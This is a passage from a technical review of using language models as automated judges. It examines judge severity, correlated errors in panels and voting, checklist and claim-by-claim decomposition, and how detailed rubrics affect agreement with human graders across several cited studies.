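| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

The twelve judges differ in severity by 219 points from the most lenient to the harshest, but their correlations all lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a judge by correlation would pick Opus 4.6 without being warned that it marks 147 points too low on average.

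The human scores for ENEM came from websites that correct practice essays, and the number of graders and how well they agreed are unknown. The claim that Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too harsh depends on those scores, but the 219-point spread compares the judges only with one another.

On the English essays, where the human scores are better documented, all eleven remaining judges marked lower than the trained raters on every set. The harshest and most lenient judges differed in average severity by 15% to 33% of the score range, compared with 1% or less for the two human raters. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

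Severity can also depend on the wording of the rubric. Paraphrasing a Portuguese rubric barely changed the judges' order from lenient to harsh, but paraphrasing an English one changed it considerably. A shop or a school therefore has to compare the judge with trusted human scores on its own material, rather than subtract a published severity figure. In Sunkavalli's tests, this calibration removed most of the average offset but left much of the other error, and severity shifted again with new model versions.

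### Why repetition did not make the scores accurate

In the audit, nine of the twelve judges reached the usual consistency standard of 0.80 with a single run per essay, and the other three needed two. Lowering the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, but changed no judge's average severity by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

Sunkavalli measured accuracy against the typical disagreement between the two trained raters of the English essays. The best judge, averaged over three runs, did slightly better than this standard on one of the four essay sets and clearly worse on the other three. On one of those three, its typical error was 3.54 points, while the two raters typically differed by 1.88.

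The simple model also underestimates the error in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 56 points too harsh on average, and the variance between runs, averaged over all the judges, was 1,877 (a standard deviation of 43 points). For three runs the formula gives a typical error of √(56² + 1,877/3), or about 61 points, but the actual typical error was 170.

Most of the unexplained error must come from disagreement over particular essays. Sonnet 4.5 consistently marks some essays far too low and others too high, so more runs do not help. Some of that disagreement also comes from errors in the human scores. $b$ is an average of errors that differ from essay to essay. This average accounts for only about 10% of the squared error for Sonnet 4.5, but about 60% for the much harsher Sonnet 4.6.

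Some of these errors may follow a pattern. On ENEM, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human mark on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this is a statistical artifact, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that the human grader overrated, and an accurate judge will score those lower.

Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays by sorting them by one human grader's marks and comparing the judges' scores with the other grader's. The judges' scores were still compressed toward the middle on two essay sets, but not on a third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth. Adding the same number of points to every score cannot correct this compression.

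*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) provides the most extreme case of stable but wrong judging. Two small open-weight judges each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
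| Average distance from the human score | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama was the more repeatable but less accurate judge. Its scores for the same answer varied by only about 0.3 points between runs but were 23 points too high on average, so averaging runs could remove almost none of its error. The weak correlations barely changed after Tiwari controlled for answer length, so differences in length did not explain them.

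All the answers came from an instruction-tuned GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. If most of its answers were poor, the judges had less difference in quality to detect, which would lower the correlations. But the human raters' scores still correlated at 0.97 with one another, which is unusually high. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's audit, two trained raters reached only 0.62 to 0.77.

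### Panels of several judges

If one judge is biased, several different judges might cancel one another's biases. For averaged scores, the panel's bias is simply the mean of its members' biases:

$$b_{\text{panel}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j$$

Averaging the scores of several judges cancels only the biases that run in opposite directions. In the essay audit, eleven of the twelve judges marked the ENEM essays too low, so the average of all twelve would still be 88 points below the human scores. That is better than the harshest judge, which was 189 points below, but worse than using Sonnet 4.5 alone. Agreement between judges does not guarantee agreement with people either. Tiwari's two judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, more strongly than either did with people.

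Panels that decide by majority vote have a similar problem, because voting doesn't correct mistakes that all the judges make. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one judge.

Yang, Hou and Yang measured the error correlation $\rho$ in panels made up of one judge voting several times at temperature 0.7. The correlation is 0 when the votes' errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. On LLMBar, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

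To predict a panel's accuracy, they let the chance of a correct vote vary from item to item. It follows a beta distribution with mean $p$, the accuracy of a single vote, and parameters

$$\alpha = p\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - 1\right), \qquad \beta = (1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - 1\right)$$

When $\rho$ is high, both parameters are small, and the chance of a correct vote is close to either 0 or 1 for most items. The votes on an item are then nearly unanimous, whether right or wrong. With $p$ = 0.8 and $\rho$ = 0.7, five votes give an accuracy of 80.7%, so the four extra votes add less than one percentage point.

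The model's predictions for LLMBar were typically off by less than one percentage point, whereas predictions that assumed independence were off by about eight. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, but this judge is a poor example of the benefits of voting because its single votes were right less than half the time.

Repeated votes by one model are the least promising kind of panel, because they share all of its biases. Panels drawn from different model families should do better, but they also performed worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Some overlap in errors is expected, because the judges had the same prompt and models from different companies learn from much the same text.

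Panels of judges from different model families are more useful against biases specific to one family. When Pombal and colleagues replaced single judges with a majority vote of judges from five families on a test of instruction-following, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Some self-preference remained because a judge could still vote on its own output. Including good judges mattered more than including many families. Excluding any judge related to a candidate model is also sensible when enough capable judges remain.

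Some systems let the judges discuss a case before deciding. Yang, Hou and Yang tried this with pairs of judges on LLMBar, and the largest gains came from pairing a weak judge with a strong one. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 had scored 90.0% alone. The researchers also counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so part of the gain may come from repairing those verdicts. These results give a developer with access to a strong judge little reason to add a weaker one.

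## Splitting the judgment into smaller questions

Decomposition asks one judge several narrower questions and combines the answers, whereas a panel asks several judges the same question. The shop might ask whether the parcel reply gives a delivery day and whether its refund period matches the policy, instead of asking how good the reply is overall.

### Four ways to split a judgment

| Split by | What the judge does with the parcel reply |
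|---|---|
| Quality dimension | Scores accuracy, completeness and courtesy separately |
| Factual claim | Lists what the reply asserts (sent on Monday, due on Thursday, refund within 30 days) and checks each claim against the records |
| Yes-or-no checklist | Answers prepared questions, such as "Does the refund period match the policy?" |
| Stage | Copies out the relevant lines of the reply and the policy, then scores from those notes |

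A claim-by-claim check examines only what the candidate response contains, so it can't find omissions. If the parcel reply left out refunds altogether, every remaining claim would be true. A checklist catches omissions because it is based on what the task requires, but it may miss a false statement that nobody thought to ask about, such as a promise of a free voucher. Proof-Before-Preference splits the judgment by stage, making the judge write locked notes before it scores.

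*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) presents DeCE, a method that uses both claims and criteria to grade long legal answers against a reference answer. The judge breaks the candidate answer into elements (claims and cited authorities), and precision is the share of these that the reference supports. The judge also turns the reference's required content into criteria, and recall is the share of these that the candidate meets. In the paper's example, the reference supports four of the candidate's six elements and the candidate meets three of four criteria, so precision is 0.67 and recall is 0.75.

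Scoring precision and recall separately can reveal differences that a single score hides. Answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had a median recall of about 1 but a median precision of only about 0.42. A smaller Llama model trained on legal texts had the highest median precision, about 0.50, but lower recall. The low precision figures probably overstate the errors, because a valid citation that is missing from the reference counts as unsupported.

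### One reply, six questions

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, describe how to build and use a checklist:

1. People divide each quality dimension into parts and write a yes-or-no question for each part.
2. GPT-4o adds more varied and more specific questions.
3. GPT-4o then removes questions that repeat others, depart from the definition of the dimension, or for which "yes" does not mean better quality.
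4. The judge answers the remaining questions, several at a time.
5. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

A short checklist for the parcel reply might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the reply say when the parcel should arrive? | Yes |
| Does that day match the shop's records? | Yes |
| Does the reply say whether the customer can get a refund? | Yes |
| Does the refund period match the policy? | No |
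| Does the reply acknowledge the delay? | Yes |
| Is the reply polite throughout? | Yes |

Five of the six answers are "yes", so the score is 0.83, or about 4.3 on the scale from 1 to 5. An expert might give the reply a 2 because the refund period is wrong. The judge answered every question correctly, but the score is more than two points too high because the combining rule gives that error the same weight as a missing apology.

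Accurate answers are therefore only part of the case for decomposition, which rests on four premises:

1. Narrow questions are easier to answer correctly than broad ones.
2. Errors in the answers are at least partly independent, so some of them cancel.
3. The parts add up to the quality that people care about.
4. A program combines the answers more safely than the judge does.

### Whether narrow questions are easier

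Lee and colleagues compared their checklists with G-Eval, a widely used method in which the judge scores each quality dimension on a scale. They tested 12 judges, from small open-weight models to GPT-4 Turbo, on summaries and chatbot replies. The checklists raised the average correlation with human scores by 0.10, but the change varied widely between judges. On summaries, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.51 to 0.52. On chatbot replies, Mistral-Small's fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

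Agreement among the 12 judges improved more:

| Measure of agreement between judges | Material | Scale scores | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | Summaries | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Chatbot replies | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Fleiss's kappa | Summaries | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Fleiss's kappa | Chatbot replies | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the statistic. On chatbot replies, alpha rose by 0.39 but kappa by only 0.11. The comparison also favors the checklist, because each scale score was a single draw at temperature 1. The checklist score is the share of "yes" answers to many questions, which averages out some of the chance variation. Averaging several scale scores would have shown how much of the gain came from the narrower questions.

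Judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared judges with human graders on seven sets of texts graded mostly on ordered scales. On all seven, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

Language models are much better suited to some narrow questions than others. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges check 320 model-written performance reviews and career statements against yes-or-no questions. Each judge graded each text 90 times at temperature 0. On average, more than 99% of the runs gave the same verdict, but the reasons varied far more. The table shows the share of runs in the largest group with matching reasons.

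| Question | Runs with matching reasons |
|---|---|
| Is the review at most 200 words long? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the statement contain at least two of the listed skills? | 92% |
| Does the review contain at least two project examples? | 96% |

A judge checking whether a response is under 200 words might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another. At least one count must be wrong, but the verdict is the same because both are under the limit. A program can count words exactly, and Shergadwala recommends leaving every such check to code.

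The 35% for the action-oriented statement is less worrying because the matching was strict. A judge that cited the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in another counted as having changed its reasons, even though both words may support the verdict. The 99% figure measures stability, not accuracy.

When the smallest judge, with 8 billion parameters, was asked whether the first sentence of the review contained both the employee's name and the review period, its agreement across runs fell to 88.6%. This result comes from one compound question and one weak model, but it supports the common advice to ask about one thing at a time.

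Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) obtained mixed results in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and gave them to eight judges, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o. When the judges compared pairs of answers, six of the eight did worst without a checklist. When they scored single answers, no type of checklist consistently worked well.

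The researchers also tried giving a judge a checklist only when it seemed unsure, meaning that its verdicts varied enough across ten runs without one. For pairs, this made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, but for single scores it made none. The human standard for single scores was weak, since the experts' own scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. A modest improvement would be hard to detect against such labels.

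### Whether the errors cancel

Suppose the judge's scores on $n$ criteria each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With ten criteria and independent errors, 10% of the original variance remains. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 55% remains, so the typical error falls by only about a quarter. At that correlation, adding more criteria cannot bring the variance below 50% of the original. The formula covers only errors that vary, not a constant bias.

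Halo occurs when a general impression influences scores that should be separate, and it is an obvious source of correlated errors. A judge that rates an essay's style highly may also overrate its argument. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation left between a judge's sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. Six inexpensive judges scored 125 Portuguese essays on five competencies, either all in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges.

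If we treat these figures as error correlations, an average of five sub-scores would have 45% of the error variance of a single sub-score at a correlation of 0.31, and 33% at 0.16. The real benefit may be smaller, because separate calls also involve separate random draws, which lower the correlation between scores even if the judge's general impression is just as strong. Sunkavalli added this test after the main study and did not report whether the essay totals moved closer to the human scores.

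Human raters also show halo. Sunkavalli compared LLM judges with two trained human raters on two sets of English essays, and no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone rater.

A larger comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that grading each criterion in a separate call did little to improve accuracy. Three inexpensive models from 2026 graded 1,021 texts on a total of 5,003 criteria, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric in a single call.

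| Judge | Cost, one criterion per call | Cost, whole rubric per call | Accuracy with the whole rubric, relative to separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | +1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | +1.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | +0.3 points |

Luna and Gemini did slightly better with the whole rubric because of one set of essays by language learners, on which each gained about six points. Without those essays, the differences ranged from −0.7 to +1.2 points and were compatible with zero. Judging each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, probably mainly because the judge writes out its reasoning and verdict for every criterion in either setup, and this output accounts for most of the cost.

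In a pilot, Lee and colleagues also found no noticeable difference between asking checklist questions one at a time and asking them together. These results are compatible with Sunkavalli's, because the halo effect can distort the profile of sub-scores without much affecting how many of them are correct. Separate calls are worthwhile when someone will act on the profile, such as a teacher deciding whether a student needs help with grammar or with argument. For a total score or a pass mark, a single call is the sensible place to start.

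### Whether the parts add up

The strongest evidence against splitting by quality dimension comes from *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which combined 25 open-weight models with 15 ways of prompting a judge and tested them on four sets of answer pairs. People had already decided which answer in each pair followed its instruction better. Two of the sets came from LLMBar, which has an ordinary part and an adversarial part designed to mislead judges. The table shows average accuracy across the 25 models.

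| What the judge does | All four sets | LLMBar, ordinary | LLMBar, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a plain verdict | 66.2% | 74.7% | 53.5% |
| Assesses each aspect in a separate pass | 63.6% | 77.1% | 42.3% |
| Assesses all aspects in one pass | 60.8% | 69.6% | 40.8% |

Assessing aspects in separate passes helped the judges a little on the ordinary pairs but made them less accurate than random guessing on the adversarial pairs. A likely explanation is that an answer that does the wrong task very well may be better on clarity, detail and tone, and worse only on following the instruction. If the judge assesses each aspect in turn, following the instruction counts as just one aspect among several, even though it should decide the result.

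Better models reduced this problem but did not remove it. With the best model for each method, a plain verdict reached 84.8%, separate passes 82.0% and a single pass 78.0%. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may be harder to mislead.

Other ways of dividing the work did better in the same experiment. Average accuracy was 67.9% when the judge analyzed each answer alone before comparing the two. It was 67.6% when the judge first wrote task-specific criteria and a reference answer, and 86.9% with the model best suited to that method. Weaker models tended to gain more from a well-chosen method. The problem therefore seems to be splitting by general aspects of quality, and questions written for the specific task are a safer choice.

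DeCE uses such task-specific criteria, and its scores correlated at 0.78 with those of legal experts, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave a single score. Yu and colleagues combined precision $P$ and recall $R$ into

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

which gives recall more weight. In the earlier example, with $P$ = 0.67 and $R$ = 0.75, the result is 0.73.

The gap between 0.78 and 0.35 exaggerates the benefit of splitting. For the 0.78 correlation, the experts also assessed precision and recall, and their scores were combined with the same formula. The high correlation therefore shows that the judge and the experts answered the narrow questions similarly, but not that the experts would accept $F_2$ as a measure of overall quality. Yu and colleagues also chose to favor recall partly because the judge matched the experts better on recall (0.80) than on precision (0.69). The samples were different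 too, since experts gave single scores to 224 answers from one model but assessed precision and recall on 100 answers from five models.

There is better evidence that a judge can draft the criteria. Experts reviewed all 979 criteria the judge had extracted from the reference answers, revised 12%, discarded 0.7%, and added 2% for points the judge had missed.

A checklist also assigns weights that nobody chose. In one example from *CheckEval*, eight questions measure how natural a chatbot reply sounds. Three of them cover clarity in slightly different words, so it determines three-eighths of the score. The reply failed only the question about staying on topic and scored 0.88. That happened to be close to the human graders' top mark, but a reply that was on topic and slightly unclear could have lost three of the eight points for one fault.

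Yes-or-no questions can also be too coarse to tell poor texts apart. When Lee and colleagues looked only at low-quality chatbot replies, the checklist often gave uniformly low scores for how well a reply used its source material. The scale scores were better at separating bad replies from worse ones.

Even sensible questions can make a judge agree less with human graders. Furuhashi and colleagues took the checklists that had reduced one small judge's agreement with people and removed their items one at a time. For about 40% of the items, removal improved agreement, though usually only slightly. Yet the researchers considered more than 85% of a sample of these harmful items usable, and many resembled criteria that people had written for the same tasks. The human graders may have given those criteria little weight or applied them inconsistently.

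### Combining the answers

A program should calculate the score because it would apply the rubric's limits every time. The judge of research artifacts described earlier called a planted fault critical and then gave a 3 or a 4, although its rubric allowed at most a 2.

Furuhashi and colleagues had the judge answer the checklist and then give a final verdict, while Lee and colleagues used the share of "yes" answers as the score. This difference may be one reason the checklists in *CheckEval* appear more useful. But the tasks and judges also differed, and neither study tried both methods on the same answers.

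A program only applies the rule it has been given, and the choice of rule can matter more than the judge's accuracy. The six answers about the parcel reply lead to very different results:

| Combining rule | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | 0.83 | A serious fault counts no more than a trivial one |
| Weighted share, with the refund period worth half | 0.50 | Someone has to choose and justify the weights |
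| Score limited to 2 out of 5 if the refund period is wrong | 2 out of 5 | One mistaken answer by the judge can decide the score |
| Every answer must be "yes" | Fail | Any mistaken "no" fails a good reply |

The last rule is harsher than it looks. If the judge is right 95% of the time on each of ten criteria, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

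A flawless candidate would therefore fail 40% of the time. To pass 95% of flawless candidates, the judge would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each criterion. Correlated errors make averaging less effective, but they reduce this problem because they concentrate the mistakes in fewer candidates.

A program also ignores everything outside its list. If the parcel reply included another customer's home address, all six answers would stay the same. A final question asking the judge whether the reply has any serious problem that the checklist does not cover can reduce this risk. A "yes" would send the reply to a person and leave the calculated score unchanged.

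### Which of the three failures decomposition reaches

Decomposition is best suited to reducing inconsistency between runs. Averaging several answers removes some of the noise, and judges usually repeat their answers to clear yes-or-no questions, though close cases remain unstable. The three models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* changed 7% to 14% of their verdicts on individual criteria when they graded the same texts again with the whole rubric in one call.

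Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces halo but does not correct severity. On the language learners' essays, all three models marked below the human raters in both setups. With one criterion per call, Luna's scores were 1.28 levels too low on average, Gemini's 0.77 and DeepSeek's 1.16. With the whole rubric in one call, the gaps were 1.05, 0.67 and 1.22. The adversarial pairs in *ReIFE* suggest that splitting by general aspects may even strengthen a preference for polished writing.

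The evidence that splitting the judgment reduces hallucination is weaker. A narrow question leaves less room for unrelated complaints, and a person can check the answer quickly. But the invented word counts in Shergadwala's experiment came from very narrow questions, and each added question gives the judge another chance to invent a fault. If a judge invents a fault on 2% of questions, independently each time, a ten-question checklist will produce at least one invented fault for about 18% of candidates.

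Claim-by-claim checking is meant to reduce missed hallucinations by making the judge consider each of the candidate's statements. The judge that checked hospital summaries this way had high agreement with clinicians, but that agreement does not show what share of the false statements it caught.

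## Detailed rubrics and reference answers

A narrow question can still be vague. If the shop asks only whether the parcel reply is accurate, the judge has to decide whether a correct delivery day makes up for a wrong refund period. The shop can settle such points in advance with a detailed rubric, and it can also give the judge a reference answer, which is a good reply to compare the candidate with.

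### Three kinds of rubric

People use the word "rubric" for instructions of very different precision.

| Kind | Example for the parcel reply |
|---|---|
| List of criteria | Accuracy, completeness, courtesy |
| Scale with described levels | Accuracy 5: every statement matches the records and the policy. 3: a harmless detail is wrong. 1: a mistake could cost the customer money. |
| Rubric for one question | Names Thursday as the delivery day: 2 points. Gives 14 days as the limit for refund claims: 3 points. Gives any other limit: −3 points. |

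A list of qualities leaves the standard to the judge. Described levels set a standard, and the shop can reuse them for thousands of replies. The last rubric fits only this customer's question, and someone who knows the right answer has to write it. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from education research, "general" for rubrics that carry over to other tasks and "task-specific" for those that don't.

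Suppose the shop's rubric says "The reply should be accurate about refunds." A more precise version would be:

> Compare the refund period in the reply with the one in the policy. If they differ, score accuracy no higher than 2. Treat different wordings of the same period, such as "two weeks" and "14 days", as a match. If the reply gives no refund period, deduct for completeness instead.

Under the vague version, the judge could give the reply a 4 on the grounds that refunds are available. The precise version specifies where to look, what counts as a match and how much to deduct for a mistake. Anyone can also check the verdict by comparing two numbers. But the precise version only covers the cases its writer foresaw. A reply that gives the right period and then wrongly says it starts on the day of the order would pass.

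Writing criteria this way helps if people know what they want before they see the candidates, the judge follows the rule it is given, and the judge can tell whether a candidate satisfies it. Experiments have found problems with all three assumptions.

### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes several possible checks for each, and keeps the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine practitioners tried it on a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Their criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

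Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities. The same criterion could also mean different things to different people. All the participants had a rule against hashtags, but one meant that the model should not extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another only objected to the # sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, a search for the # sign, which suited only the second.

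The nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale when asked whether the finished checks matched their grades. The sample is small, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had supplied. Examiners who have marked the same kind of essay for years would probably revise their criteria less. Some of the drift may have made the criteria worse. A person who relaxes "every" to "most" may have learned that the rule was too strict, or may have grown used to the model's mistakes.

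Criteria drift is therefore a reason to write the rubric in rounds. The shop could draft it, grade a few dozen replies, revise it, and regrade the earlier replies under the new version. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The experiment does not support writing a long rubric before grading any replies and treating it as final.

### Judges that find the error and still award the marks

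For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution with marks for each step, and a transcript of the student's work. The judge analyzed the steps and then gave a score. The table compares these scores with those of the expert graders.

| Grader | Same score as the expert | Off by two points or more |
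|---|---|---|
| Second human grader (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

Gemini identified the student's error correctly in some of its least accurate scores. One student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x* and did the rest of the problem with the wrong function. Gemini labelled this a major error but gave credit for the later steps because they followed logically from it, and awarded 11 points out of 14 where the expert gave 2. In another answer, Gemini identified that the student had checked only the first few terms of a sequence and had left a term out of a sum, but it gave 10 points where the expert gave 5.

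These cases resemble the judge of research artifacts that called a planted fault critical but still scored the artifact too high. That judge's rubric prescribed a lower score, whereas it is less clear that the judges here broke a written rule. How much credit to give after an early mistake is a marking convention, and a list of marks per step may not state it. If the graders shared an unwritten convention, their 82% agreement came partly from common training, and the judges failed partly because the rubric was incomplete.

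The breakdown of Gemini's 64 large errors fits that reading. Mao and colleagues attribute 26 to how heavily a mistake should count, 20 to gaps in logic that the judge treated too leniently, and 18 to missing or unconventional steps. None came from a failure to recognize a valid alternative method.

Changes to the prompt did not help. Telling Gemini to verify the work before scoring raised its share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Telling it to continue the student's reasoning where that was unclear raised the share to 33.9%, and voting raised it to 31.2%. Gemini and Qwen still had less than 40% exact agreement when the prompt included two graded answers to the same problem as examples. Untidy writing was not the main cause of the errors. When the researchers rewrote 72 badly misjudged answers in a standard format, the scores for 64 were still at least two points off. A fairer test of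 detailed rubrics would have added the graders' deduction rules to the prompt, such as giving no credit for steps based on the wrong function.

The same judges did better on model-written solutions to the same problems. Gemini matched the expert on 67.6% of these solutions. Mao and colleagues suggest this is because students' mistakes are less predictable than models'. A school that tests a judge on model-written answers will probably overestimate how well the judge marks pupils' work. The study used only 14 problems, so the size of the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

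### Whether a candidate meets the criterion

The largest test of precise criteria comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion consists of a specific expectation and a positive or negative number of points. The grader marks it as met or not met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, with 41,180 criteria in total and a median of 12 per answer. About 70% of the criteria described content the answer should contain, and the rest described content it should avoid.

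HealthBench validated its grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its marks with 60,896 marks from physicians. It reports a macro F1 of 0.709, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707. Macro F1 suits this data because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A program that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

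A score of 0.71 looks modest for criteria this specific, but physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of the cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that two physicians agree with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and that the grader agrees with a physician within the same range. By the usual standard, the grader is about as good as another physician. That standard is low here, because when two physicians disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, either at least one of them is wrong or the criterion has no single correct reading.

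Borgohain and Mariathas's findings suggest that clearer wording of the criteria would have done little to reduce the physicians' disagreement. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. Criteria with more evaluative language produced somewhat more disagreement, but wording and length together explained about 1%. Most of the variation depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference.

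These results suggest that a shop or a clinic would gain little by refining criteria that are already specific, and that it should first give the judge all the relevant facts. But the study only compared existing criteria and rewrote none, so it doesn't show how much improving a poor criterion would help. The physicians' marks also cover only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations. In the Google study, 85% of the criteria applied to only one conversation, and the validation doesn't cover criteria of that kind.

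Identical wording can also lead different judges to the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gave every judge the same criterion texts and examined the errors that the decision model Jev made with the most confidence. The LLM judges repeated 96.0% of these wrong verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the share was 86.5%.

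The judges may have misunderstood the criteria in the same way, or the human raters may have followed conventions the criteria did not mention. For most of the material, the raters had worked from the original benchmarks' instructions, while the judges read the researchers' own version. Either way, a second judge with the same rubric is a poor check on the first. Sharing a rubric also does not remove differences in severity, as the essay audit showed.

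An older experiment, *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), separates the quality of the questions from the quality of the judge's answers. It used eight questions about conversations between users and a technical-support assistant, on matters such as naturalness, citations and conciseness. Most offered four answer options, each with a description. A ninth question asked how satisfied the user would be. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all nine questions. A small neural network, trained on human grades, then combined these answers to predict each annotator's satisfaction. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with the annotators' satisfaction in 223 real conversations.

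| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The judge's direct answer on satisfaction | 0.14 |
| The judge's answers to all nine questions, combined by the network | 0.35 |
| The annotator's own answers to the eight specific questions, combined by the network | 0.63 |

The last row is fairly encouraging for written criteria, because eight questions captured much of what made people satisfied. The judge's answers lost a large part of that information. On redundancy, conciseness and efficiency, they correlated with the annotators' answers at only 0.03 to 0.06. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, and a current one would surely do better, but the comparison would be worth repeating with any judge. If people's answers to a rubric predict their overall verdict and the judge's answers do not, rewriting the rubric is unlikely to fix the problem.

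Hashemi and colleagues treat the correlations as the more important result, but they also report that the typical error fell from 0.90 to 0.42 points on the four-point scale. Always guessing the average gave an error of 0.82. This drop is hard to reconcile with the correlations. In their synthetic conversations, where guessing the average also gave 0.82, the full method had a typical error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40, but a correlation that low would ordinarily leave an error of at least 0.75. Unless the researchers calculated the correlations separately for each annotator, the two figures don't fit together, and it is more cautious to rely on the correlations.

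### How much detail helps

Early evidence suggested that the amount of detail in a rubric hardly mattered. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested judges on eight datasets with 34 quality criteria. In one prompt they asked for a score for overall quality, in another they named a criterion such as "logicality", and in a third they also defined the criterion and described each score. For logicality in stories, a 1 meant "full of absurd things" and a 4 meant that the story largely made sense apart from one or two things. The table gives the average correlation with human scores for four of the judges.

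| Judge | Overall quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

Murugadoss and colleagues found that more detailed rubrics produced an overall gain of at most 4%. GPT-4 Turbo did almost as well with only the criterion's name, although the smallest Llama model benefited more from the detail. The gains may be small because a description such as "largely makes sense" adds little to "4 out of 5", and a capable model already knows what a logical story is. The experiment used general scales and did not test rubrics written for one question.

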